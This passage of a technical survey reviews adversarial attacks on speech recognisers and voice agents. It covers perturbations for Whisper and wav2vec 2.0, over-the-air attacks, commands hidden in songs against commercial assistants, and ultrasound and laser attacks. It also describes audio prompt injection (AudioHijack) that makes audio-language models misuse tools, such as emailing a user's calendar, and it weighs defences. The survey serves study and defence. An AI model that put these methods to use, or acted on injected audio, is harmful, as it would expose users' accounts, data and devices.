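All of these attackers needed the recogniser's gradients. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, used only the model's output probabilities, but they attacked a much simpler model, a small network that sorts one-second clips into commands such as "yes", "no", "left" and "stop". Their attack only had to change which of a few words the network chose, much like changing an image label, and did not have to produce a whole sentence.

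The attack uses a genetic algorithm. It makes many copies of a clip, adds different random noise to each, and scores each copy by the probability the model assigns to the attacker's chosen word. Copies with higher scores are more likely to become parents of the next generation. The algorithm mixes pairs of parents, occasionally adds fresh noise, and repeats the process for up to 500 generations. The noise changes only the lowest 8 bits of some of the clip's 16-bit samples.

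Alzantot and colleagues tried to alter each of 500 clips so that a speech recogniser would label it as each of nine other commands. They succeeded 87% of the time, with a median of 37 seconds per success. Twenty-three people labelled 1,500 of the successful clips, giving the original word for 89% and the attacker's word for 0.6%. The remaining clips may have been unclear before they were altered, but Alzantot and colleagues published no figure for unaltered clips.

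The method does not scale well to full sentences. *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018) reports 35% success for two-word targets on DeepSpeech. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) ran the genetic algorithm on seven full recognisers. They aimed only to cause errors of any kind, yet the word error rate rose by just 8 to 20 percentage points.

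### Newer recognisers

DeepSpeech and Lingvo are old systems, but targeted attacks also succeed on two later families in wide use, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper, when the attacker has the model. Developers first train wav2vec 2.0 on unlabelled recordings, from which it learns general features of speech, and then on transcripts. OpenAI trained Whisper on roughly 680,000 hours of transcribed audio.

In the same comparison, Olivier and Raj ran the Carlini and Wagner attack on 100 clips per recogniser. It produced the exact target every time on three versions of wav2vec 2.0, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 32 to 35 dB. At 30 dB the speech has a thousand times more energy than the perturbation, and a higher figure means a quieter perturbation. On two recognisers of an older design, the attack succeeded 66% and 91% of the time, with much louder perturbations. These tests all used audio files, and the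 attack is harder when the sound is played aloud. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, reached 40% at best, with audible noise.

Whisper copes unusually well with ordinary noise, but *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) shows that this does not protect it against noise computed to cause errors. The largest Whisper model had a word error rate of 32.6% when random noise had as much energy as the speech, and 45.3% when a computed perturbation had about 1/3,000 of the speech's energy.

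For targeted attacks they had to modify the method, because the first piece of the transcript was especially hard to push towards the target. Doubling its weight in the loss solved this. The shares of clips that Whisper then transcribed exactly as the attackers wanted were:

| Model size | English-only | Multilingual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny | 94% | 82% |
| Base | 100% | 76% |
| Small | 82% | 53% |
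| Medium | 76% | 65% |
| Large | no such model | 82% |

Each figure comes from only 17 clips, so one clip changes it by about 6 percentage points and the ranking of the models means little. Attacks on the larger multilingual models did require louder perturbations. Adding random noise to the input before transcription weakened the untargeted attack on the base model, cutting the word error rate from 90.3% to 35.6%, but it raised the error rate on normal speech from 3.4% to 9.6%.

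In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) compute one sound of about a second that can be put before any speech without changing the speech itself, instead of computing a new perturbation for each recording. In tests on audio files, Whisper large-v3 then transcribed the attackers' sentence and nothing else 83.9% of the time, and a faster variant did so 96.0% of the time. Whisper writes its transcript piece by piece and stops when it produces an end marker. The sound makes it write the attackers' sentence first and then the end marker, so it never transcribes the real speech. *Muting Whisper* (2024) used a similar sound to make Whisper return an empty transcript.

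This attack suits Whisper better than wav2vec 2.0, which chooses the letter for each frame separately, so a sound at the start has little effect on later frames. On wav2vec 2.0, Liu and colleagues tested only whether the sound could insert a phrase before the real transcript, and it did so 94% to 99.9% of the time. These attacks are no longer inaudible, because a listener would hear an odd noise followed by normal speech.

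Attackers without access to the model do less well, because targeted attacks barely transfer between recognisers trained in the ordinary way. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, found limited transfer between DeepSpeech and a more recent recogniser. Models first trained on unlabelled speech are an exception. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, used two such models to make 85 adversarial examples and tested them on others. Six models that had learned from the same kind of audiobook recordings got 50% to 81% of the target words right. Two that had learned from different recordings got about 20%, and four without this first training stage got 6% to 8%. When the researchers trained the wav2vec 2.0 network without that stage, attacks hardly transferred to or from it. They think such training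 leads different models to learn similar features. The scores count individual words, and a transcript with 80% of the target words is often not the command the attacker wanted.

Attacks that only garble the transcript transfer much more widely. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports untargeted attacks that carry over from one size of Whisper to others and to wav2vec 2.0, while people transcribe the same audio with a word error rate of 5.47%. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) attacked the part of a recogniser that converts sound into internal features, using several public models as surrogates. The attack raised the word error rates of seven other recognisers from 2–4% on clean English speech to 20–64%. For OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-transcribe the rate rose from 2.2% to 46.1%, whereas random noise of similar strength raised it only to 6.7%.

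Errors on that scale are much worse than the misspellings that make most untargeted attacks on speech uninteresting. An attacker can't use them to issue a command, but could use them to hide the words in a recording from software that searches transcripts. Olivier and Raj give the example of someone uploading hateful speech to a platform that filters it by transcript.

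## Adversarial speech played through a loudspeaker

Phones and meeting-room systems take sound from a microphone, so an attacker usually cannot give them an audio file directly. Carlini and Wagner's altered recordings stopped working when played through a loudspeaker. In an over-the-air attack, the altered sound must still fool the system after passing through a loudspeaker, the room and a microphone.

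### What a room does to a sound

Small loudspeakers reproduce very low and very high frequencies badly, and microphones often cut out everything beyond human hearing, so any part of the perturbation at those frequencies disappears. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, therefore limited the perturbation to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, where they had seen the least distortion.

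The room does more damage. Sound travels straight from the loudspeaker to the microphone, then arrives again, later and usually weaker, after bouncing off walls and furniture. The room impulse response, h, is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker made one instantaneous click. Its first entry is the direct sound and the later entries are echoes. Any recording amounts to a long series of clicks of different heights, so the microphone receives the sum of all their echoes:

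x_h(n) = x(n)·h(0) + x(n−1)·h(1) + x(n−2)·h(2) + …

This operation is a convolution, written x ∗ h. Suppose a file contains the samples 4, −2, 1 and the room returns a single echo, half as strong, two samples later, so that h = (1, 0, 0.5). The microphone then records 4, −2, 3, −1, 0.5. The third sample rises from 1 to 3 because the echo of the first sample adds 2 to it. The recording is therefore a mixture of the values the attacker computed.

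Real impulse responses are far longer. At 16,000 samples per second, sound travels about 2 centimetres per sample, so an echo that travels one metre further arrives about 47 samples late. The reverberation time is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 dB. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) measured it in three ordinary rooms for *IMPERIO* and found values of 0.64 to 0.80 seconds, or more than 10,000 samples. The response also changes whenever somebody moves the loudspeaker, the microphone or a chair, so an attacker can't know it exactly.

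The direct sound from a loudspeaker loses about 6 dB each time the distance doubles, while the echoes are roughly equally loud throughout the room. A microphone close to the loudspeaker therefore records mostly direct sound, and one across the room records mostly echoes. Fans, traffic and other voices add noise.

Rooms also make ordinary speech harder to recognise. Lingvo, the recogniser that Qin and colleagues attacked, had a word error rate of 4.47% on clean files and 15.42% on clean speech in simulated rooms.

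### Simulating many rooms

Athalye and colleagues made their turtle work from many angles by averaging over simulated views. For sound, the attacker averages over simulated rooms:

maximise over x′: E_{h∼H} [ P(t | x′ ∗ h) ]

Here x′ is the altered recording, t the sentence the attacker wants, and H a distribution of room impulse responses. The gradient is easy to compute because convolution is a weighted sum. Raising sample m of the file by one raises sample n of the microphone's recording by h(n−m). Schönherr and colleagues modelled the room as an extra layer before the recogniser's neural network and computed gradients through both.

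The attack program describes a room by ten numbers: its length, width, height and reverberation time, and three coordinates each for the loudspeaker and the microphone. It draws these at random, with floors from 2 by 2 to 15 by 15 metres and reverberation times up to one second. A simulator turns the numbers into an impulse response, and the program updates the recording ten times before drawing another room. Processing ten seconds of audio takes about 80 minutes on a computer without a graphics card, and four times as long with the longest impulse responses tested.

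Yakura and Sakuma used 615 real impulse responses, recorded by acoustics researchers, and added random noise at each step. They tested each ingredient's contribution using the target "hello world". The band limit, the impulse responses and the noise each failed alone. Combining the band limit and the noise worked, but only when the added sound had over twice the energy of the music meant to hide it. Adding the impulse responses cut the energy needed by a factor of 22 for a cello piece and 36 for a pop song.

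The simulated rooms used to build an attack may not need to vary much. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), attacks built with a single simulated room worked almost as well as those built with 32 or 128. This suggests that the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone matter more than the room's dimensions. The same pattern held with real playback, though the attacks worked much less well.

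### Three early experiments

All three early attacks were white-box and targeted, but they differ in almost everything else:

| | Yakura and Sakuma | Qin and colleagues | Schönherr and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recogniser | DeepSpeech | Lingvo | Kaldi |
| Playback | Real loudspeaker; FM radio | Simulated only | Real loudspeaker |
| Rooms used to build the attack | 615 recorded responses | 1,000 simulated rooms | Simulated rooms, drawn at random |
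| Rooms used to test it | One meeting room | 100 other simulated rooms | A laboratory and three ordinary rooms |
| Distance | About 0.5 m | Varied | About 2 to 4 m; 1 to 6 m in one test |
| Target | Two or three words | Full sentences | Chosen sentences |
| Exact success | 100% for six selected recordings | 63% to 65% | 0 to 5 of 20 recordings |

For each of six combinations of music and phrase, Yakura and Sakuma played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours per combination. They reported the quietest version that DeepSpeech transcribed as the target all ten times, which is why the success rate is 100%. A version that works 80% of the time has about a one-in-nine chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so with hundreds of candidates the true rates are probably somewhat lower. Still, an attacker who can rehearse would choose a version the same way.

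They also broadcast the recordings by FM radio to a portable receiver in the same room, and a microphone recorded the receiver's output. This worked about as well as the loudspeaker. If it also works at longer range, an attacker could reach many devices with one broadcast, without approaching any of them.

Qin and colleagues made adversarial recordings that worked in simulated rooms not used to generate them, but they acknowledge that their examples do not fully work over the air.

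The *IMPERIO* experiments are the most informative of the three because the researchers played their recordings in real rooms that the attack had no information about. In each test, they played 20 recordings, minus a few too distorted to play, five times each. The word error rates below compare the transcript with the attackers' target sentence, so a lower rate means a better attack.

| Room | Reverberation time | Loudspeaker in view of the microphone | Loudspeaker hidden |
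| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lecture room, 77 m² | 0.80 s | 40.0%; 2 of 20 exact | 71.3%; none exact |
| Meeting room, 38 m² | 0.74 s | 55.3%; 1 of 20 exact | 62.0%; none exact |
| Office, 31 m² | 0.64 s | 74.0%; 1 of 20 exact | 82.7%; 1 of 20 exact |

The hidden loudspeaker was under a table in the two larger rooms. For the office test, it was outside the room with the door open, and one recording still produced the exact sentence.

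Among the three ordinary rooms, the attack did best in the one with the most echo, but in the laboratory, which had adjustable acoustics, more echo clearly made it less successful. With a reverberation time of 0.42 seconds in the laboratory, 5 of 20 recordings produced exactly the target transcription. At 0.65 seconds none did, unless the simulated impulse responses were long enough to include the late echoes, in which case 2 did. The ordinary rooms also differed in where the loudspeaker and microphone stood, which may have mattered more than the echo.

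Schönherr and colleagues also compared recordings built for rooms in general with recordings tailored to the laboratory, and concluded that the general ones were clearly better. The general recordings did have lower word error rates, with 42.2% against 65.0% when the original recording was speech and smaller gaps for music and birdsong. But the counts of exact transcripts don't support the conclusion, because both types produced 6 out of 60 across the three kinds of sound. By either measure, knowing the room gave the attacker little advantage.

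Most of these recordings failed, but an attacker can make many in advance and needs only one that works. With a copy of the recogniser, the attacker can test them in any room and keep the best. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2019) ran tests in an echo-free chamber, but these are weaker evidence because echoes are what make the attack hard.

### Surviving the room or staying unheard

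Perturbations that still work when played through a loudspeaker are much easier to hear than those that only work as files. Yakura and Sakuma's six recordings had signal-to-noise ratios between 0.2 and 13.4 dB, compared with 32 to 35 dB for the file-only attacks on wav2vec 2.0. At 0.2 dB, the music and the perturbation have almost equal energy.

Yakura and Sakuma played each adversarial recording to 25 listeners online. Between 32% and 56% heard something abnormal, such as a bad phone line or birds in the background, so an attack like this could pass as poor sound quality. Nobody made out the target phrase, and even with a list of eight phrases to choose from, at most two of the 25 picked the right one.

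Attackers can try to hide the added sound with auditory masking, which still works after the sound travels through a room. At each frequency, the room strengthens or weakens the speech and the perturbation by about the same factor, so a perturbation masked at the loudspeaker is also masked at the listener's ear. Qin and colleagues use this to justify computing the masking threshold once, from the clean recording. This holds approximately, as long as most of the echo's energy arrives within one analysis window, about an eighth of a second. However, masking limits how much sound the attacker can add, and the perturbation needs to be louder to survive echoes and noise.

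The two groups that measured this both found a cost:

| | Without masking | With masking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qin and colleagues: exact success in simulated rooms | 63% | 50% |
| Listeners who heard noise in a single clip (6% for clean clips) | 100% | 83% |
| Listeners who judged the clip different from the original | 95% | 71% |
| Schönherr and colleagues: exact success in the laboratory, short impulse responses | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
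| The same, long impulse responses | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Masking made Qin's recordings less conspicuous, but at 83% they were still far from inaudible, and much easier to notice than the masked files that did not have to work after being played in a room.

Protopopov found the opposite in 2026, when he attacked wav2vec 2.0 using more than 700 simulated rooms, a portable speaker and a laptop's microphone. Without a masking penalty, the recording produced the exact target in none of ten plays. With a small penalty, it did so in four of ten, and the word error rate against the target fell from 44% to 9%. He credits the masking, but his program raised the penalty only after the attack had succeeded in every simulated room. The masked recording therefore had 11.5 hours of optimisation and the unmasked one had one hour, which may explain the improvement. He also tested only one recording for each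 setting.

His other tests show that the room simulation is essential. Without it, the attack failed every time, even with masking, and about 87% of the words were wrong. The number of steps grew exponentially as he raised the penalty, and he stopped while the sound was still audible.

### Inserting a command

Liu and colleagues avoid much of this conflict because their one-second noise comes before the victim's speech and does not have to be hidden under it. To prepare it for playback, they trained it with 271 measured room impulse responses, random filters and noise. They also added up to two seconds of silence on either side during training so that it did not depend on exact timing.

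They played the noise from a portable loudspeaker while a phone or a car's own speakers played the victim's speech. A laptop recorded both. The phrases included "Unlock the front door" and "Make a purchase". The ranges below cover up to three recognisers, all known to the attacker:

| Setting | Background noise | Phrase inserted | Transcript replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office | 42 dB | 91% to 95% | 90% to 97% |
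| Studio apartment | 60 dB | 84% to 92% | 85% to 92% |
| Parked car, engine off | 46 dB | 97% to 100% | 97% |
| Parked car, engine running | 50 dB | 97% to 100% | 93% |
| Car at 40 to 50 mph | 66 dB | 77% to 83% | 73% |

These are by far the best over-the-air results for chosen text, and the attack also worked while five people talked freely near the laptop. But in the indoor tests, the loudspeaker was only 20 centimetres from the laptop for inserting a phrase and 10 centimetres away for replacing the transcript. At 20 centimetres, the direct sound is about 23 dB stronger than at 3 metres, roughly the distance in the *IMPERIO* laboratory, and it drowns out most of the echoes. The results show that the attack survives a loudspeaker, a microphone and moderate noise at close range, but not that it works from across a room.

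The noise is also noticeable. Liu and colleagues shaped it to resemble a phone notification or a car horn, but listeners rated its naturalness at 2.4 to 2.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.1 for real environmental sounds. Still, someone who hears one strange chime may ignore it.

A transcribed command has an effect only if some software acts on it. Sadasivan et al. (2026), in *Attacker’s Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, also played adversarial noise through the air, but to audio-language models, which take sound as input directly and can answer or act on it.

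### Garbling a transcript

An attacker who only wants the transcript to be wrong has an easier task, since almost any error will do. For this attack, the word error rate compares the transcript with what the person said, so a higher rate means a more successful attack.

The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* changes the internal features that a neural network extracts from speech, instead of adding noise to the recording. The attacker changes these features by up to 10% of their overall size, and a vocoder (software that generates sound from features) produces a new recording from them. The attacker chooses the change that most disrupts transcription by a surrogate model, the small version of Whisper. On audio files, the attack gave this model a word error rate of 75.43%.

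The researchers played altered versions of 100 English utterances by three speakers through a loudspeaker and recorded them on smartphones. The word error rate was 78.23%, against 7.45% for clean recordings played and recorded in the same way. Playback explains only a small part of the errors, and the attack was no weaker when played in the room. The changes probably survive because they are part of the voice itself, whereas a faint added pattern can be lost in the echoes. The researchers call the test an initial validation. It used one indoor set-up, with the phone facing the loudspeaker and the volume fixed.

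This attack also needs a recording of the speech in advance. It can disguise a clip the attacker plays, but it can't garble live speech, because the attacker would have to alter words before hearing them. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) tries to overcome this limit on wav2vec 2.0 by using a language model's predictions to guide the added sound.

### Loudness at the source and at the victim

Every group tested its attack in its own rooms with its own equipment, so their success rates are hard to compare. Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026), in *Room for Error*, built a fast simulator of over-the-air attacks and ran more than 8 million evaluations, alongside some real-world tests. Taking acoustics into account raised the word error rates of Whisper and wav2vec by up to 94.5% in relative terms, enough to turn a rate of 20% into about 39%. Attacks in earlier work did markedly worse in real rooms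 than in simulated ones, so the simulator's results are better evidence of which acoustic factors matter than of how often an attack would succeed.

Cullen and colleagues also replace the usual signal-to-noise ratio with two measures, one of how noticeable the attack is at its source and one of how strongly it affects the victim's recogniser. A single ratio is adequate when the speech and the perturbation come from the same loudspeaker, because the room affects both in the same way, but not when a person speaks in one place and the attacker's device plays sound from another.

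Suppose the victim speaks one metre from the microphone, at 60 dB, and the attacker's device produces 50 dB at the same distance. Counting only the direct sound, if the device is 4 metres from the microphone, its sound arrives at 38 dB, which is 22 dB below the speech. At 25 centimetres, it arrives at 62 dB, which is 2 dB above the speech. The device is equally loud in both cases, so somebody standing next to it would be equally likely to notice. Quoting only the 22 dB would make the sound seem quieter than it is to that bystander, and quoting only the 50 dB would leave out its level relative to the speech at the microphone, which decides whether the attack works.

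## Commercial voice assistants and voice agents

Most of the attackers in the speech experiments so far could inspect the recogniser they were attacking. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft do not publish the models behind their voice assistants, so an attacker cannot inspect them. An attack on a device also has to do more than fool a recogniser, because the device must detect its wake word, such as "Okay Google", then understand a command and carry it out.

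### Commands hidden in songs

*CommanderSong* (2018) introduced the idea of hiding commands in music. The researchers altered songs so that the open-source recogniser Kaldi, whose internals they knew, would transcribe a command. The songs also worked on the recogniser of the Chinese speech company iFLYTEK, and the researchers concluded that the attack affected popular apps such as WeChat.

The songs did not work on American assistants. In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) played them to Google Assistant, Google Home, Amazon Echo and Microsoft's Cortana, trying eight commands ten times each. No device acted on any of the commands.

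Their own attack used the speech-to-text services that the same companies sell, which return a transcript and a confidence score for any recording. Chen, Yuan and colleagues assumed that a company's devices run the same recogniser as its service, or a similar one. About 1,500 queries per service gave them enough data to train a small surrogate model. They then altered each song to fool both the surrogate and Kaldi.

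Neither model was enough alone. An attack that relied only on transfer worked for 26% of commands on the devices. A surrogate trained on 5,100 queries, without the Kaldi model, produced one working command out of four against Google's service and none against Google Home. In earlier work on image-recognition services, 800 queries were enough for a transfer rate above 90%, though the images were simple handwritten digits.

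With both models, the attack worked for nearly every command in tests from October 2019:

| Company | Commands that worked on the speech-to-text service | Commands that worked on a device |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 10 of 10 | Assistant 10 of 10, Home 9 of 10 |
| Microsoft | 10 of 10 | Cortana 10 of 10 |
| Amazon | 4 of 10 | Echo 10 of 10 |
| IBM | 10 of 10 | No device; 10 of 10 when played aloud, recorded and sent to the service |

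Across the devices, 49 of 50 commands (98%) succeeded under a generous definition, which required only that at least one altered song make the device obey at least twice in up to 30 plays. In a separate test of eight commands, with the loudspeaker 5 to 15 centimetres from the device, the songs worked in 46 of 80 plays. One Echo command worked from 2 metres away.

The Amazon row also casts some doubt on whether the service and the device are alike. Amazon's service failed on some plain synthetic recordings of the commands, but the Echo always understood these recordings. The two may use different models, or the Echo may accept a command on weaker evidence.

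Seventy people listened to the altered songs online. On average, 66% heard noise and 16% thought somebody was talking, but nobody made out even half the words of a command on first hearing. Chen, Yuan and colleagues compared this with mixing a synthetic voice into the song. When they made the voice loud enough to work about as often as their attack, 43% of listeners recognised most of the command the first time. The computed perturbation therefore hides the command better than mixing in a voice does. Concealment is its only advantage, because a plain synthetic command with no music worked every time.

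### Attacks that need only the transcript

A company can hinder attacks of this kind by not returning confidence scores. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) introduced Occam, an attack that used only the service's final transcript but needed about 30,000 queries.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *When Evil Calls*, reduced this to at most 1,500 queries per recording and delivered the sound through a video call. Their attack, TAINT, can target either a service that transcribes the call or a voice assistant in the victim's room that picks up the sound from the victim's computer.

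Call software degrades a perturbation by compressing the sound, suppressing noise and sometimes losing packets of data. When Liu, Yu and colleagues passed earlier attacks through Zoom, the *CommanderSong* and *Devil's Whisper* recordings failed ten times out of ten. Occam's all worked, but with a louder perturbation, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 9.4 dB compared with 15.3 dB without the call. TAINT avoids the frequencies that call software filters out, and achieved a signal-to-noise ratio of 16.0 dB over Zoom with a twentieth of Occam's queries.

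It then worked for all ten commands on each of four speech-to-text services, over each of five call applications. Assistants in the room were harder:

| Condition | Worked on the first try | Worked within three tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four recognisers, five call applications, loudspeaker within 0.5 m | 4 to 10 of 10 | 5 to 10 of 10 |
| Google Assistant over Zoom, 1.5 m | 3 to 6 of 10 | 6 to 8 of 10 |
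| Google Assistant over Zoom, 0.5 m, somebody talking on the call | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

All ten commands worked within ten tries while somebody was talking. The attack on Cortana worked for five out of ten commands on a very poor connection that lost 6% of packets.

More recent attacks have focused on hiding the changes from listeners. *Hearing Without Noticing?* (2026) reports tests on five commercial speech services and three voice assistants. Of 200 listeners, 55.6% took the altered recordings for ordinary audio, an improvement of more than 20% over earlier methods.

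### What the vendors did

Vendors have acknowledged some of these reports, but there is little evidence that they fixed anything. Chen, Yuan and colleagues had contacted the companies and were still waiting for answers when they published. Their clearest sign of a change was in Apple's Siri, where seven of their recordings worked in January 2019 but none did from July. When they then mixed plain synthetic commands with music, only one of eight worked, so they suspected that Apple had updated Siri to ignore speech over music. An unrelated update could also have stopped the recordings from working, since even a small change to a recogniser can defeat an adversarial recording.

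The website for *EvilHarmony*, another attack on commercial recognisers, includes replies from Google and Microsoft. Google's reward programme rated the researchers' report high impact and paid them $5,000. Microsoft rated it low severity and passed it on to the product's team. Neither reply mentions a fix. The different ratings may reflect how the two companies classify such problems as much as how exposed their products are.

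### Attacks on the microphone itself

Some attacks on the same devices exploit the microphone and need no weakness in the recogniser. In DolphinAttack, the attacker plays a spoken command as ultrasound, which people cannot hear, and the device receives it as speech. *Devil's Whisper* lists Siri, Google Now and the Amazon Echo among DolphinAttack's targets.

The attacker varies the strength of a very high tone in step with the speech. If v(t) is the speech, f the tone's frequency (above 20 kHz) and m the depth of the variation, the sound in the air is

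s(t) = (1 + m·v(t)) · cos(2πft)

A perfect microphone would record only ultrasound, which the device's filters would discard. Real microphone circuits are slightly non-linear, so their output also contains a little of s(t)². Squaring the cosine gives a constant ½ plus a tone at twice the frequency. Once the filters have removed everything ultrasonic, what remains of s(t)² is

½ + m·v(t) + ½·m²·v(t)²

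The middle term is the spoken command, now at ordinary pitch inside the device.

Light Commands also targets the microphone, but with a laser. The microphone responds to changes in the light's brightness as it would to changes in air pressure, so an attacker with a clear line of sight can silently send it speech.

Both are sensor attacks, since someone who listened to the device's recording would also hear a command. Updating the recogniser can stop an altered song, but it would not stop these attacks. Defences have to be in the hardware and signal processing, such as shielding the microphone or detecting the distortion produced by the last term of the formula.

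### When the listener is a language model

The assistants in the older tests turned speech into text and carried out recognised commands. An audio-language model takes in sound directly, together with any typed request, and generates a free-form answer. Some of these models can also call tools by generating a request in a fixed format, which other software then uses to search the web, download a file or send an email.

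Voice agents built on language models that take audio directly give attackers more targets and more ways to reach them. People give these models recordings to transcribe or summarise, and some agents automatically fetch audio from web pages and messages. An attacker may therefore be able to deliver the harmful sound as a file, without playing it through a loudspeaker in a room or using a wake word. The model receives the user's request and the recording as one input, with no firm boundary between instructions and the material to be processed. Attackers already exploit the same weakness in text through prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in documents.

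Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, carried this over to sound with an attack they call AudioHijack. The attacker knows the model's internals and can alter a recording, but does not know what the user will ask about it. The core of the attack is

minimise over x′: E_{c∼C} [ L(M(x′, c), r) ]

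where x′ is the altered recording, c a user's request drawn from a set of examples C, M the model, r the response that the attacker wants and L the loss. This is expectation over transformation again, with requests in place of camera angles or rooms. It matters a great deal here. Recordings built around a single request succeeded 18% to 65% of the time with new requests, depending on the behaviour, while those built around many succeeded more than 77% of the time.

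The altered recording makes the model write the attacker's text as its own answer, even though the recording contains no spoken instruction. The text can be a refusal, a false claim, a link to a fraudulent site or a tool request, and the software then acts on it.

Two additions make the attack stronger and harder to notice. The first increases the model's attention to the recording. Attention weights determine how much each earlier part of the input counts when the model produces the next piece of its answer, and in failed attacks the user's request got most of the weight. The second addition uses echoes, which hinder attacks played aloud, as a disguise. It shapes the perturbation like the echoes of a room, so the recording sounds as if it was made in a slightly reverberant place.

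### AudioHijack's results

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested 13 openly available models with 100 new requests for each target response. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% across six kinds of behaviour. For the five that did not involve tools, the averages over all 13 models were 84% to 94%. The attack was least successful against SpeechGPT, at 15% to 42%, because that model converts sound into a vocabulary of only 1,000 units, which limits the attacker's options.

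Only three of the models could use tools. They ran an unwanted web search in 91% to 100% of trials. A two-step attack, in which the model read the user's calendar and emailed it to a stranger, succeeded in 95%, 83% and 59% of trials. The lowest rate was for Voxtral Mini, a small model from the French company Mistral, which often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

The attack worked less well on longer recordings. When the attackers altered only 15 seconds of a clip, its success rate against one small model fell from 97% on a one-minute clip to 58% on a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds raised it back to 89%.

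The experiments involved no human listeners, so the claim that the perturbation is imperceptible rests on computed measures of sound quality. The signal-to-noise ratios, about 29 to 30 dB, compare the altered recording with the original after the echo was added and therefore exclude the echo itself, which a listener who knew the original might notice.

The researchers then sent recordings to three commercial voice services. The figures are the percentages of trials in which the service behaved as the attackers wanted:

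| Behaviour | Microsoft: Phi-4-multimodal | Mistral: Voxtral Mini | Mistral: Voxtral Small |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denies being able to hear the recording | 88 | 97 | 57 |
| Refuses the user's request | 98 | 93 | 65 |
| Gives false information | 83 | 55 | 37 |
| Gives a fraudulent link | 67 | 52 | 14 |
| Adopts another persona | 53 | 71 | 55 |
| Misuses a tool | 58 | 65 | 41 |

These rates show that hijacking works on a commercial service, but they are higher than an attacker could generally expect, for two reasons. For each behaviour, Chen, Wang and colleagues sent 50 attacks, all of which had already succeeded on their own copy of a model. Two of the three services also run versions of the open models on which the researchers had built the recordings. The third, Voxtral Small, has the same audio component as Voxtral Mini but a different language model, and its rates are mostly much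 lower. The results therefore provide little evidence about services whose developers publish no related model.

The researchers submitted the recordings as files through the companies' programming interfaces and defined the tools themselves. They did not test a phone, a smart speaker or any other finished product, which might have its own permissions and warnings. They told both companies about the problem and sent them sample attacks, but reported no reply.

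### Sounds played to Qwen2-Audio

Sadasivan et al. tested attacks played through the air, which AudioHijack did not. They attacked Qwen2-Audio, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with full knowledge of its internals. They tried to craft a few seconds of noise that would make the model produce text such as "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events" or "Hey Qwen, send money to X".

The noises worked every time when given to the model directly as audio files. To test them over the air, Sadasivan et al. played a noise from a laptop's loudspeaker, recorded it on an iPhone and gave the recording to the model. Noises not prepared for playback never worked. They then randomly shifted the noises in time, removed frequency bands and added other noise while building them, and success rose to 100%. Removing frequency bands helped most, perhaps because small loudspeakers and microphones lose some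 frequencies anyway.

The 100% success rate is based on ten answers generated with different random seeds, so it is little evidence of how well the attack works in other rooms, on other devices or at other distances. Success meant only that the model wrote the target text. No calendar or bank account was connected, and the researchers acknowledge that they left out wake-word detection and password checks. The experiment shows that a sound played in a room can make an audio-language model write chosen text, but not that the money would have been transferred.

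They also played noise over people's recorded speech to make the model's transcripts less accurate. In tests on audio files, the louder of two adversarial noises produced a word error rate of 55%, compared with 21% for random noise of the same strength.

### Defences for voice agents

Telling the model to be careful barely helps. Sadasivan et al. added an instruction to ignore background noise, and their "Hey Qwen" attack still worked every time. Chen, Wang and colleagues put a warning and examples of hijacked answers into the prompt, and for most behaviours the success rate fell by less than 7 percentage points. When they asked the model to check whether its answer matched the user's request, it caught 28% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 4% of normal exchanges. Detection was worst when the attack made the model refuse a request or deny hearing anything, since such answers look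 harmless.

Processing the sound gave mixed results. Compressing and decompressing the recording with the neural network EnCodec completely stopped Sadasivan's played noise. Changing the sampling rate by 20% also stopped it, although the attack still worked when the same change was applied to the original file. Against AudioHijack, a detector that filtered or resampled the recording and looked for changes in the model's output did little better than guessing. AudioHijack's perturbation has the form of an echo, which may be why simple filters do not remove it.

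Nobody tried to defeat the EnCodec defence, but a similar one mostly failed once the attack accounted for it. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that lowering the sampling rate to 16 kHz and raising it again stopped all ten of their attack recordings. When they rebuilt the recordings with that step included, nine in ten worked again, and four in ten worked when they had only a rough guess at the rate.

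The most promising detector for AudioHijack uses the model's attention weights. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared the weight on the recording with the weight on the user's request, and trained a simple classifier to separate hijacked from normal exchanges. It caught 93% of attacks (recall), and 98% of its alarms were real (precision).

They then tried an adaptive attack that pushed the model's attention less strongly towards the recording. The detector's recall fell to 69% and its precision to 90%, while the attack's success rate dropped by no more than 10 percentage points. This was a mild test because they turned down one setting and did not optimise against the detector itself. Tramèr and colleagues broke a speech defence by optimising against it directly, so a determined attacker might do better here too.

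Even at the originally reported performance, the detector could raise too many false alarms to be practical. If half of the test exchanges were attacks, a recall of 93% and a precision of 98% imply false alarms on about 1.9% of normal exchanges. If one exchange in a thousand were an attack, the detector would then raise about 20 false alarms for every attack it caught.

### Simply speaking the command

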